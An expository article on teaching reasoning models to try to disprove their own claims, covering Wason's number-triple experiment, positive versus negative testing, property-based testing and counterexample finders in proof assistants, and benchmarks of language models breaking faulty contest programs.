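# Training Reasoning Models to Try to Disprove Their Own Claims

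## What it means to try to disprove a claim

Trying to disprove a claim means searching for evidence that it is false before accepting it. This is most effective against universal claims, which cover every case of some kind, such as the claim that a program sorts every list or that every number with one property also has another. A single counterexample, meaning a case that meets the claim's conditions but violates its conclusion, disproves a universal claim. Checking cases that agree with the claim can prove it only if the number of possible cases is finite and someone checks them all. Reasoning models, language models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, often make universal claims because people use them to prove theorems, repair programs and explain data. A model that looks only for supporting evidence will often find some even when the claim is false.

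A counterexample can be much harder to find than to check, as the Jacobian conjecture shows. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, which turn one set of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches or squashes space near each point. The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller put into its current form in 1939, says that whenever this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample in three variables that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) recounts. Checking it takes a few lines of algebra. The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the point (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can undo it. In *A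 digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao counted roughly 1,300 coefficients that all had to vanish, compared with 120 that can be chosen freely in a general polynomial of that degree. He thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to find the counterexample.

A counterexample is easy to check, even if it was hard to find. A search that finds no counterexample doesn't prove the claim by itself, and how much it should increase our confidence depends on how good the search was.

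Alpöge's model was working on a question that people had given it, so its success is evidence of an ability. Whether a model habitually looks for counterexamples to what it has just concluded, without being asked, is a separate question. In *Testing for the Disposition to Think Critically* (1992), the philosopher of education Stephen Norris made this distinction for human students, calling an ability "spontaneous" if a person uses it without prompting and "stimulated" if it appears only on prompting. In an experiment he ran with a colleague, simple hints, such as a reminder to think about the meaning of the words, nearly doubled high-school students' scores on a critical-thinking essay test. The hints could help only students who already knew how to do the thinking, so Norris took the gain as a measure of ability that students had but weren't using.

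He also described a two-step test for the difference. The first step is a task on which the ability would plainly be useful, but whose wording doesn't suggest using it. Success is evidence of both ability and habit. Failure is ambiguous, because the person may lack the ability, have it but not think to use it, or think of it and decide against it. To tell these apart, the second step gives hints that start vague and become more leading. This is worth doing because someone who lacks the ability needs teaching, while someone who doesn't think to use it needs practice at noticing when it applies.

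### Wason's number triples

The best-known experiment on the habit predates the terminology. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, the students wrote down their own triples with a reason for choosing each one, and the experimenter told them after each triple whether it fitted. They were to announce a rule only when highly confident. After a wrong announcement, the session continued until the student found the rule, gave up or had used 45 minutes.

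The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. The starting triple suggests a more specific rule, such as even numbers going up by two, and every triple that fits the specific rule also fits the general one. A student who tries only triples like 8, 10, 12 will get a "yes" every time.

In Wason's experiment, six of the 29 students announced the correct rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one first, and one never announced a rule. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on the same game, reports that 21 students had found the correct rule by the end. Wason sorted the triples by whether they were compatible with a reason the student had written down. The ratio of incompatible to compatible triples averaged 1.79 among the six and 0.24 among the 22. Fifteen of the 22 produced no incompatible triples before their first announcement.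 The 22 also tried fewer triples before announcing a rule, 3.7 on average compared with 8.0 for the six.

In one protocol, a 19-year-old tried 1, 3, 5, then 16, 18, 20, then 99, 101, 103, and announced that the rule was a progression of adding two, because the numbers "can hardly have any other connection". Told this was wrong, she proposed that the middle number was the mean of the outer two. She then proposed that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third, which is the same rule in other words. She gave up after 45 minutes. In more than half of all cases in the experiment, the first triple after a wrong announcement still fitted the rule that the experimenter had just rejected.

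A high ratio, in the measure that later work on language models has borrowed, can come from moving freely between hypotheses as well as from trying to disprove one. Wason compared each reason with the triple it was written for and with all later triples. One successful student wrote 8, 10, 12 for "even numbers increasing in two's" and then 2, 6, 10 for "even numbers increasing in four's". The second triple fits its own reason but eliminates the earlier one, so it adds to the incompatible count. The instructions also asked students to use as few triples as possible, which would not have encouraged extra checks.

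Wason's design amounts to the first of Norris's two steps, so it can't show whether the students were unable to test their guesses or just didn't think to. Wason himself wrote that those who repeatedly announced wrong rules were "unable, or unwilling". But there are signs that most of the students had the ability. Of the 13 who made exactly one wrong announcement, ten gave the right rule on their next try, and they used more varied triples than those who went wrong again. A single "no" from the experimenter seems to have served as the prompt. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), a later set of experiments, found that undergraduates consistently looked for disconfirmation when they only had to assess a hypothesis, but switched to another strategy when they also had to come up with it. A reasoning model checking its own work is in the second situation. In his closing remarks, Wason also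 distinguished the readiness to reason well from the capacity, and tied readiness to "a disposition to refute, rather than vindicate assertions".

### Which tests can refute which guesses

Trying cases that your hypothesis rules out is the right strategy for Wason's puzzle but wrong as general advice, as *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) showed. For years psychologists had read the experiment as showing a "confirmation bias" that this strategy would correct. The paper distinguishes a positive test, which tries a case that should fit if the hypothesis is true and refutes it if the answer is "no", from a negative test, which tries a case that should not fit and refutes the hypothesis if the answer is "yes". Which test can refute a wrong hypothesis depends on how the cases it covers overlap with those the true rule covers.

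Take the guess "increasing by two" throughout, and vary the true rule.

| The guess is... | True rule | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| narrower than the rule | any increasing numbers | 6, 8, 10 gets "yes"; no positive test can refute | 2, 4, 7 gets "yes" and refutes |
| broader than the rule | consecutive even numbers | 1, 3, 5 gets "no" and refutes | 2, 4, 7 gets "no"; no negative test can refute |
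| overlapping with the rule | three even numbers | 1, 3, 5 gets "no" and refutes | 4, 6, 2 gets "yes" and refutes |
| disjoint from the rule | decreasing numbers | 6, 8, 10 gets "no", as every positive test does | 6, 4, 2 gets "yes" and refutes |

The first row describes Wason's game. In the second row, the advice to run negative tests fails, because anything that doesn't increase by two also isn't a run of consecutive even numbers, so every negative test agrees with the guess. The last row can't occur in Wason's game as long as the guess covers 2, 4, 6, which the player knows fits the rule. If the guess is exactly right, no test of either kind refutes it.

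Even in the first row, a negative test might not disprove the guess. Someone who tries 6, 4, 2 against "increasing by two" hears "no", as they would if the guess were right, and learns nothing about whether the guess is too narrow. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) make this point in *FALSIFYBENCH*, where they restate the scheme for a language-model version of the game.

A player doesn't know which row applies. Klayman and Ha argued that one can still make a reasonable bet, and the argument is short. Let *t* be the share of all cases that fit the true rule and *h* the share that fit the guess. Let *a* be the chance that a randomly chosen positive test refutes the guess, and *b* the same for a negative test. The cases that fit both rule and guess make up *h*(1 − *a*) of the total. Counted from the other side, they are *t* − *b*(1 − *h*). Setting the two equal gives

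*a* = 1 − *t*/*h* + *b*(1 − *h*)/*h*.

If the guess covers about as many cases as the rule, so that *h* = *t*, this reduces to *a* = *b*(1 − *t*)/*t*. Whenever fewer than half of all cases fit the rule, *a* is larger than *b*, so a positive test is more likely to refute the guess. For example, if 100 cases in 1,000 fit the rule and the guess also picks out 100, with 60 in common, a positive test refutes the guess 40 times in 100, and a negative test 40 times in 900, or about one time in 23. Someone with a theory of which stars have planets, or who gets a rare disease, should therefore test mostly the cases the theory picks out, provided it picks out about the right number.

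Wason's puzzle violates the assumption about size. If the numbers come from a large range, about one triple in six is in increasing order, but hardly any increase by exactly two, so the guess covers far too few triples, all of which also fit the rule. Such situations do occur and are difficult, but I would not treat them as typical. Neither did Klayman and Ha, who thought that most phenomena worth predicting are rare and that most serious hypotheses are about the right size.

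An experiment by Ryan Tweney and colleagues, which Klayman and Ha describe, supports this distinction. It kept Wason's rule and changed only the feedback, which now labeled each triple "DAX" (increasing) or "MED" (everything else). People did much better, although they ran even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and ran positive tests of both. Any triple they expected to be MED was one their DAX guess excluded, so testing for MED gave them cases that refuted their DAX guess, even though they weren't trying to refute it.

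Disconfirmation is a goal, and negative testing is one strategy that sometimes serves it. Theorems and program specifications show the difference clearly because they usually run in one direction, from conditions to conclusion. Klayman and Ha discuss a card puzzle with a claim of this form, that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only a vowel paired with an odd number refutes it, so turning over a consonant doesn't help. Similarly, a polynomial map whose determinant varies from point to point cannot refute the Jacobian conjecture, because it doesn't meet the conjecture's conditions. Anyone trying to disprove such a claim has to test cases that meet its conditions and choose the ones most likely to fail, such as zero, the empty list or two equal entries.

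### Training methods and proof assistants

One way to teach a model to try to disprove its own claims is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen example outputs so that similar outputs become more likely. The developer needs examples of attempted disproof, which may come from people or from a model given special instructions.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward is checkable when a mechanical procedure can compute it, for example by comparing the final answer with a stored one, running a program's tests, or running a proof checker. Such rewards usually depend only on the end result, so training strengthens a habit in the intermediate reasoning only if it tends to lead to higher-scoring results.

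The proof checker is typically part of a proof assistant, which combines a language for writing statements and proofs with a program that checks every step. Most language-model work with proof assistants uses Lean. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used another, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* to verify Alpöge's map on the day he announced it. Disproving a universal statement in Lean means proving its negation, most directly by giving a counterexample and showing that it works.

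Lean does not check that a formal statement expresses what its author meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. The statement that (*n* − 1) + 1 = *n* for every natural number *n* therefore looks true but fails when *n* = 0. Researchers call this kind of mistake a misformalization, and it can turn a true theorem into a false statement that no prover can prove.

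Ordinary training of this sort may not produce the habit. A reward that compares a model's answer with a stored one requires problems that have answers, so most training problems are sound, and a model loses little reward by never questioning their premises. Provers are trained on similar problems, which come largely from textbooks, competitions and libraries of known theorems, and apart from misformalizations the statements are true. If only proofs are rewarded, every attempt at a false statement scores zero, even one that finds a counterexample. Looking for counterexamples to true statements also leaves less time for proving them.

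Rewarding correct answers should encourage at least some checking, because a model that catches its own mistakes gives more correct answers. But checking a calculation is narrower than looking for a case that would overturn the conclusion, and a model's results can improve without it doing more of that search. When Jhaveri and colleagues switched on written-out reasoning in the same models, the models succeeded more often at Wason's game, but their ratio of incompatible to compatible tests did not rise.

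## How testing tools made the search for counterexamples routine

Programmers and users of proof assistants also tend to trust their own guesses, but since about 2000 they have had tools that search for counterexamples. These tools test a general claim on many cases and report any counterexample they find. Some start automatically whenever a user types in a new claim, so users don't have to remember to run them.

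### Property-based testing

A unit test runs a program on one input and compares the output with an answer the programmer worked out beforehand. A property-based test checks a general rule on many inputs that the computer generates. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced a tool that did this for Haskell programs. The programmer wrote each rule as a function, and the tool ran it on random inputs. Similar tools now exist for other languages, including Hypothesis for Python.

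*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a faulty version of quicksort, a standard sorting procedure. The function takes the first number in a list as its pivot, sorts the smaller and larger numbers separately by calling itself, and puts the pivot between the two results. Any other numbers equal to the pivot belong to neither group, so they are lost, and [3, 1, 3] becomes [1, 3]. A programmer who tests the function on [3, 1, 2], or any other list without repeats, gets the right answer.

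To write a property-based test, the programmer first needs a property, a rule that should hold for every valid input. For quicksort, the output should be in order and contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of a property as the claim that, for every input *x* that meets the program's conditions, a relation *P* holds between *x* and the output *f*(*x*).

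The generator produces the test's inputs. Hypothesis has ready-made generators for common types such as lists of integers, and programmers can combine them to build more complicated inputs. The oracle decides whether each output is acceptable. Naziri and colleagues point out that an oracle checking only whether the output is in order will pass a quicksort that drops elements, however many lists the generator produces. A correct program will fail the test if the generator produces inputs that the program doesn't have to handle, or if the oracle checks for something that the program was never supposed to guarantee.

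Random counterexamples can be large and hard to read, so the tools also shrink them. Suppose the first list on which the faulty quicksort fails is [14, −3, 8, 14, 60]. Hypothesis tries removing elements or replacing them with simpler ones, and keeps a change only if the test still fails. Removing −3, 8 and 60 leaves [14, 14], and simplifying the numbers gives [0, 0]. The function returns [0] for this list, so a programmer can guess that the bug involves repeated elements.

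### The chance of missing a bug

If each generated input triggers a bug with probability *p*, independently of the others, then one input misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* inputs all miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default. If each input has a 1% chance of exposing a bug, the chance that all 100 miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and reducing that to 1% takes 459 inputs. If each input has a 0.1% chance, 100 inputs miss the bug 90% of the time.

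The value of *p* depends on both the bug and the generator. The faulty quicksort fails exactly when a list contains a repeated value. For lists of ten integers, each drawn uniformly from a fixed range, the chance of a repeat depends on the size of the range.

| Number of values in the range | Lists with a repeat (*p*) | Chance that 100 lists all miss the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.0045% | 99.6% |
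| 1,000 | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 99.96% | practically zero |

All three rows use the same program, property and number of tests. With a million values to draw from, the test would need about 100,000 lists to match the miss rate of 100 lists with a thousand values. This is why improving the generator often helps more than running the test for longer.

Claims with conditions are harder to test because most random inputs don't meet the conditions and so can't refute the claim. Bulwahn (2013), in *Counterexample Generation for Higher-Order Logic*, counted the sorted lists among all those his testing tool generates up to a given size. Up to size 10, as the tool measures size, 511 of 125,673 lists were sorted. Up to size 14, 8,191 of 1.4 billion were. Suppose a claim about sorted lists is false for one sorted list in four. If a generator picks evenly from all the lists up to size 10, each list has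 about a 0.1% chance of exposing the error, and 100 lists miss it 90% of the time. If it picks only from the sorted lists, the chance is 25%, and ten lists miss the error 6% of the time.

The same problem affects tools that go through all inputs systematically. One of Bulwahn's test claims was that a sorted list stays sorted after removing repeats. Checking every list up to size 14 took 404 seconds, and size 15 exceeded the one-hour limit. A generator that built only sorted lists checked lists up to size 20 in less than a second.

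Reasoning about a claim before searching for counterexamples can help more than searching faster. *Integrating Testing and Interactive Theorem Proving* (Chamarthi, Dillinger and colleagues, 2011) discusses the claim that no isosceles triangle with whole-number sides has a third side that is greater than 256 and equal to the product of the other two. The claim is false, but its only counterexamples have one side of length 1 and two equal sides longer than 256. If a generator picks each side uniformly at random from 1 to 1,000, about three in every two million triples will be counterexamples. Working out first that one side must be 1 leaves only the length of the equal sides to choose. The paper's tool, the ACL2 Sedan, uses a theorem prover to simplify each claim before testing it, which can make a nearly hopeless search trivial.

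### Counterexample finders in proof assistants

Users of a proof assistant have already written the property down, since it is the statement they want to prove. Suppose a user believes that reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each list and then joining them. In the proof assistant Isabelle, which writes rev for reversing and @ for joining, the statement is

rev (*xs* @ *ys*) = rev *xs* @ rev *ys*.

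Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019) use this example in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*. Quickcheck, named after the Haskell tool, runs automatically and displays the counterexample *xs* = [*a*₁], *ys* = [*a*₂]. On the left-hand side, joining the lists gives [*a*₁, *a*₂], and reversing that gives [*a*₂, *a*₁]. The right-hand side gives [*a*₁, *a*₂], because reversing a one-element list leaves it unchanged. The two sides differ whenever *a*₁ and *a*₂ do. The correct statement has rev *ys* @ rev *xs* on the right.

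The false statement does hold if either list is empty, or if both lists repeat the same pattern, as [1] and [1, 1] do. A user who tried only such cases would miss the mistake. Isabelle's developers keep the statement in the system's own tests, where both random and exhaustive testing must refute it. The same test file contains the true statement that reversing a list twice gives back the original, for which neither method may report a counterexample.

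Quickcheck turns a statement and the definitions behind it into a program and runs it on concrete values. According to *Automatic Proof and Disproof in Isabelle/HOL* (Blanchette, Bulwahn and Nipkow, 2011), it can check millions of cases within seconds. At first it used only random values, which can miss even obvious counterexamples. In one of the paper's examples, a user means to state that item length *xs* + *n* of the joined list *xs* @ *ys* is item *n* of *ys*, but types *xs* instead of the final *ys*. Random testing typically misses the typo even after hundreds of attempts, because the random values of *n* nearly always point past the end of the list. Exhaustive testing, which tries every combination of values up to a size limit, immediately finds a counterexample with two one-element lists. Such cases were common enough that the developers made exhaustive testing the default.

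Both kinds of testing have trouble with claims that something exists. One such claim is that every palindrome consists of some list followed by its own reverse, as [*a*, *b*, *b*, *a*] does. The list [*a*] is a counterexample, but Quickcheck can't confirm this by trying values, because there are infinitely many candidates for the first half. It therefore has a symbolic mode, which leaves parts of the input undetermined and fills them in only as needed. For [*a*], it needs to check only two cases. An empty first half gives an empty list, and any other first half gives a list of at least two elements, so neither gives [*a*].

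Nitpick, Isabelle's other main finder, looks for a small structure in which all the definitions hold and the statement fails, rather than running the statement as a program. It first fixes the size of each type, for example two elements and five lists. It then represents each function as a table that relates inputs to outputs. Whether a pair belongs in the table is a yes-or-no question, so the search becomes a problem in Boolean logic. Nitpick passes this problem to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a combination of yes and no values satisfying a set of constraints. If there is no solution, Nitpick tries other sizes. For the statement about reversed lists, the lists [], [*a*₁], [*a*₂], [*a*₁, *a*₂] and [*a*₂, *a*₁] are enough to show the failure.

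The natural numbers don't fit into a finite table, so Nitpick keeps only those from 0 to *K* − 1, for some limit *K*, and treats larger ones as undefined. A claim about all natural numbers is then evaluated as false if one of the kept numbers violates it, and usually as unknown otherwise. Leaving out the large numbers can hide a counterexample, but it doesn't create a false one.

Lean has a smaller tool, plausible, which resembles the original QuickCheck. When a user calls it during a proof, it tests the current goal on random values, then shrinks and prints any counterexample it finds. If it finds none, it lets the user continue but marks the goal as unproved. The tool helps users search for counterexamples but doesn't make searching a habit, because they have to decide to call it.

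The ACL2 Sedan, by contrast, automatically tests both the statement the user entered and the intermediate steps of its proof. Automatic provers sometimes replace a goal with a more general one, which can be easier to prove but may be false. When testing refutes the general version, the ACL2 Sedan makes the prover go back and try another approach.

### How many false statements the tools refute

To get many false statements, Bulwahn altered known theorems by swapping arguments or replacing one constant with another. He took 400 altered statements from each of 13 Isabelle theories, on subjects such as arithmetic, sets, lists and graphs, and gave each tool 30 seconds per statement. In a smaller experiment, he put typos into the deletion procedures of three kinds of search tree and tested 70 claims that the procedures preserve the tree's structure. The table shows his combined results.

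| Method | Altered theorems refuted (of 5,200) | Claims about trees refuted (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2,643 | 30 |
| Exhaustive testing | 2,726 | 35 |
| Exhaustive testing with generators built from the claim's conditions | not reported | 40 |
| Symbolic testing | 2,827 | 49 |
| Nitpick | 2,866 | 15 |

Each tool refuted between 51% and 55% of the altered theorems. Some alterations leave a theorem true, so the tools refuted a higher share of the false statements. These were easy cases, though. Bulwahn chose theories that the tools could mostly execute, and warned that some altered statements were ones no user could type in.

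The claims about trees were harder, because a random tree seldom has the required structure. Symbolic testing did best on these claims. The table gives the result for random testing with 20,000 inputs per size. With 2,000, random testing refuted only 20 claims. Nitpick had trouble with large programs and refuted none of the 20 claims about one kind of tree.

The methods also succeeded on different statements. Quickcheck instantly refuted a false claim about integer division that took Nitpick seven minutes. Nitpick found a four-vertex counterexample to a claim about graphs in a few seconds, while exhaustive testing took about a minute and random testing found none in 100,000 attempts per size. Of 400 statements about greatest common divisors, symbolic testing refuted 228, Nitpick refuted 216, and the two together refuted 239.

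A case study of hotel locks shows how much the search depends on the generator and on the wording of the claim. Each new guest gets a card with two keys, the previous guest's and a new one. If the lock's current key matches the old key on the card, the lock opens and switches to the new key, which should shut out the previous guest. But suppose Joe checks in, Eve checks in for the same room before he has used his card, and then Joe checks in again. His latest card doesn't work because the lock's current key is still the old key on his first card. He tries the first card and gets in, and now the lock accepts Eve's card too.

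Random and exhaustive testing failed to find this sequence in ten minutes, even after Bulwahn reworked the claim to make it easier to test. Quickcheck found it within a few seconds with a generator that produced only sequences of events the system allows. Nitpick failed on the same description of the system, but succeeded on another that recorded the current state of the locks and cards instead of the history of events.

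### What happens in practice

For *Property-Based Testing in Practice*, Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 experienced users of the method at Jane Street, a financial technology company. These developers used it mainly in "high-leverage" situations, where a property is especially easy to identify and test. They expected the tests to run quickly as part of the normal test suite, and they valued the properties as documentation because properties describe what the code should do. Goldstein and colleagues list better generators, speed, shrinking and ways to judge whether a test is effective among the areas for improvement. Since everyone they interviewed already used the method, at a company that relies on it heavily, the study provides little evidence about why other programmers never start.

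Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, measured how many bugs property-based tests catch. They made small deliberate changes, known as mutations, to the code of Python projects and checked which tests caught them. The average property-based test caught about 50 times as many mutations as the average unit test. A property-based test usually runs on many inputs and a unit test on one, so a large difference per test is expected. The advantage per input would be much smaller.

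Property-based tests that looked for exceptions, checked types or checked whether something was in a collection were over 19 times as effective at finding mutations as other property-based tests. None of these tests requires a full description of what the program should do, so a programmer who can't write such a description may still catch many errors. But mutations may differ from the mistakes people make, and they may cause crashes and wrong types more often.

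Ravi and Coblenz also varied the number of inputs and found that 76% of the mutations the tests caught were caught within the first 20. If each input had only a 1% chance of exposing a mutation, 20 inputs would expose 18% of them, so most of the mutations caught must have been much easier to trigger. Running a test a little longer would catch few more of these easy mutations, and finding rare bugs would take either a very long run or a better generator.

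### What made the practice stick

Blanchette and colleagues, who developed tools for Isabelle, wrote that users might forget to call the tools at the right moment, especially the counterexample finders, because of a "natural tendency to trust their own conjectures". They therefore let the tools run automatically on every new statement. They reported that users had become so used to Quickcheck's feedback that they rarely noticed how much it helped, and that grateful users often wrote to say that Quickcheck or Nitpick had saved them hours of work. Paulson and colleagues attributed Quickcheck's popularity partly to the fact that it starts automatically.

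This is testimony from the people who built the tools. None of these works compares users whose tool starts automatically with users who have to start the same tool themselves, which would be a stronger test. But the explanation fits Norris's experiment with high-school students, in which simple hints brought out abilities the students already had.

The automatic start can't be the whole explanation, because a tool can start automatically only if the user has nothing extra to write. In a proof assistant, the statement is the property, and evaluating it on a case serves as the oracle. Quickcheck derives the generator from the definitions, whereas an earlier tool for the proof assistant Agda expected users to write special generators themselves. *αCheck* (Cheney and Momigliano, 2017), which describes a similar tool for checking the design of programming languages, likewise treats it as a great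 advantage that the theorems a language should satisfy already provide the properties. In ordinary programming, somebody still has to write the property or get a language model to write it. The Jane Street developers used the method mainly where properties were easy to write, which suggests that the effort of stating a property matters at least as much as the effort of starting a tool.

There is better evidence that speed matters. According to Blanchette and colleagues, Quickcheck ran on every statement by default because it was so fast, although Nitpick occasionally found counterexamples that Quickcheck missed. Bulwahn observed that where both tools work well, users normally prefer Quickcheck because it responds sooner. In his evaluation, random and exhaustive testing had nearly reached their final totals within half a second, and all the methods had done so within four seconds. It is worth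 waiting a few seconds if errors are common, and Bulwahn thought that most statements don't hold when users first enter them, usually because of a typo or a missing assumption, though he based this on common experience and gave no count.

An automatic tool also has to avoid getting in the way. Quickcheck displays nothing unless it finds a counterexample, and Paulson and colleagues say people like it partly for this silence and partly because it starts automatically. Frequent false alarms would probably teach users to ignore the messages, but the evidence for the value of silence is little more than the developers' remark.

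Finally, the tools return something that the user can check. Chamarthi and colleagues used the ACL2 Sedan to teach hundreds of first-year students. The students knew how to run a program on an input but had never come across program verification, which means proving that a program does what it should. A beginner might claim that reversing *x* twice always gives back *x*. The tool shows that this fails when *x* is 0, which is not a list, and also displays values for which the claim holds. By comparing these values, the student can see that the claim needs the condition that *x* is a list. The paper reports this as teaching experience and doesn't measure how much students learned.

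The counterexample has to be small for this to work, but shrinking is only one way to get a small one. Isabelle's Quickcheck had no shrinking in 2011 and had little need for it, because exhaustive testing tries small values before larger ones and so tends to find a small counterexample first.

### What the tools can miss

A bounded search is good at finding simple mistakes. Cheney and Momigliano found their tool extremely useful for catching typographical errors and other "shallow" bugs. But brute-force testing alone could not find "deep" bugs, such as a well-known flaw in old versions of the programming language ML that depended on how several features interacted.

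Some false claims about sets hold for every finite set, so a tool that tries larger and larger finite sets will never disprove them. One is the claim that if a function from a set to itself never gives two elements the same value, it must reach every element of the set. This is false for the natural numbers, where adding 1 to different numbers always gives different results but never gives 0.

The difficulty also arises in research. Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, used Isabelle to study an argument in population ethics whose premises are supposed to contradict each other. Under one standard reading of "best", and assuming that "better than" is transitive, the premises contradict each other only if the number of possible worlds is finite. A counterexample to the claim that the premises are inconsistent is a structure in which they all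 hold, and here every such structure has infinitely many worlds.

Testing tools also can only check statements they can execute. Of the 5,200 altered theorems in Bulwahn's evaluation, random testing could run about 4,400, and in a theory of real analysis it could run only 61 of 400. Many of the statements were about elements of an unspecified type, so a counterexample in any type refutes them, but the choice of type can greatly affect how many a tool can run. In a theory about graphs, exhaustive testing refuted 212 of 400 statements with small finite types but only 4 with the integers, because few of the statements were executable with integers. Symbolic testing can run more statements, but it still misses some false ones, such as the claim that some natural number equals its own successor. It keeps trying larger numbers without ever establishing that none will work.

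No tool can test a property that nobody has written down. If a test for quicksort checks only that the output is ordered, it won't catch missing numbers. The same problem arises in a proof assistant when a user formalizes a claim incorrectly but the resulting statement is still true. Quickcheck tests only the statement the user entered, so if that statement is true but weaker than the user intended, there is no counterexample to find.

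When an automatic testing tool finds no counterexample, it is easy to mistake that result for proof. A test can pass without checking the claim's conclusion if none of the generated inputs meet the claim's conditions. Even when the inputs are valid, the strength of the evidence depends on *p*, the chance that a single input would refute the claim if it were false, and we usually don't know *p*. Suppose we think a claim is as likely to be false as true, and that *p* is 1%. After 100 inputs without a counterexample, the probability that the claim is false falls from 50% to 27%. If *p* is only one in a million, the same 100 inputs leave the probability at almost exactly 50%.

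## Can the model find a counterexample when asked?

The most direct way to measure whether a model can refute a claim is to give it a false one and ask for a counterexample. Incorrect programs work well for this because a computer can check a counterexample by running them. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses such programs to build a test called REFUTE.

Each item pairs a problem from Codeforces, a programming contest website, with a submitted program that fails on some inputs. An input counts as a counterexample only if it meets the problem's conditions, such as a limit on the length of a list.

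The model reads the problem and the wrong program, then writes a short program that prints an input. Writing code lets it produce inputs with thousands of numbers, which are needed to expose some mistakes. The checker confirms that the input meets the problem's conditions and feeds it to both the wrong program and a correct one that the model hasn't seen. If the outputs differ, the model has succeeded. For the faulty quicksort in the previous section, printing [3, 1, 3] would be enough.

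In February 2025 even the best models did badly. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting and able to run code and see the results, broke fewer than 9% of the programs, though its official Codeforces rating implied that it could solve up to about 48% of the problems from scratch. It still did badly when it was also shown a correct program. The models rarely generated many random inputs of a kind likely to cause trouble, as human contestants often do. When Sinha and colleagues told them to search this way, most models did worse overall, but they broke a further 6% of the programs that had survived before.

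### Later scores on wrong programs

Those results are now out of date. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger test, UOJ-Bench, built from the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese contest site. Users of the site can "hack" each other's accepted programs by submitting an input that makes them fail. The easy set has 479 programs that fail the site's standard tests. The hard set has 1,046 programs that passed those tests before another user hacked them. The table shows the single-attempt success rate, in percent.

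| Model | Problems solved | Easy programs broken | Hard programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.8 | 61.4 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.6 | 50.7 | 36.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4 | 31.1 | 20.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 | 12.1 | 9.0 |

By October 2026 the scores were much higher. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same two sets on its own copy of the judge. Claude Opus 4.8 broke 77% of the easy programs and 67% of the hard ones, and the best scores in the comparison were 79% and 77%. GPT-OSS-120B, which both studies tested, scored 29% and 20%, almost the same as before, so the rise comes mostly from better models, not an easier procedure. Gemini 3 Pro is a fairer baseline for the rise than Claude Opus 4.5, which did unusually badly at everything in the first study.

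Repeated attempts help a lot. With up to 100 attempts per program, Gemini 3 Pro broke 93 of 100 programs sampled from the hard set. Researchers call the share of problems solved in at least one of *k* attempts pass@*k*. If every program had the same 44% chance of breaking on each attempt, eight attempts would break 99% of them. Seven remained unbroken after up to 100 attempts, so some programs are much harder to break than others. Xu and colleagues examined programs that survived repeated attempts. Most either had subtle errors that only very specific inputs expose or used randomness in ways that make a breaking input hard to construct, even for experts.

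Over ten rounds, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well when told what went wrong with its last attempt as it did with ten independent attempts. At about a dollar per program, checking the roughly 100,000 programs the site receives each year would cost $100,000, compared with under $500 for its ordinary tests.

### Is refuting easier than solving?

Refuting looked far harder than solving in REFUTE, but it looks easier in UOJ-Bench. All eight models that Xu and colleagues tested there broke a larger share of the wrong programs, even in the hard set, than the share of problems they solved. Both comparisons are imperfect, because the 48% in REFUTE is an estimate from a contest rating and the percentages in UOJ-Bench cover different selections of problems. The solving task has 672 problems, many of them extremely difficult, while the hard set can include up to ten wrong programs for the same problem.

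In principle, a model that can solve a problem can also refute wrong solutions to it. It can write a correct program, run both programs on many inputs and report any input on which they differ. But as with property-based tests, random inputs seldom expose a rare error, so a correct program is little help unless the model has some idea of which inputs to try. This is probably why a correct program wasn't enough for the models in REFUTE.

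A model can also refute a program without being able to solve the problem. It may notice that a number will grow too large for its type, or that the program will exceed the time limit on a long list. Whether refuting or solving is easier therefore depends largely on how the test's builders chose the wrong programs. We can learn little about refuting in general from a score of 9% or 77% unless we know how hard the errors were to find.

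A model may also find a counterexample without recognizing it. In UOJ-Bench, the judge runs a reference solution, so it can pick out the one success among 100 attempts. A model working alone sees what the wrong program prints but not what it should have printed, and it may be unable to work that out.

### When the answer is written in prose

Mathematical statements in ordinary language are harder to use because no program can run them. *One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known!* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CounterMath, a set of 1,216 university-level statements in algebra, topology, real analysis and functional analysis, built from four Chinese textbooks of counterexamples. The model has to judge each statement true or false, ideally by giving an example.

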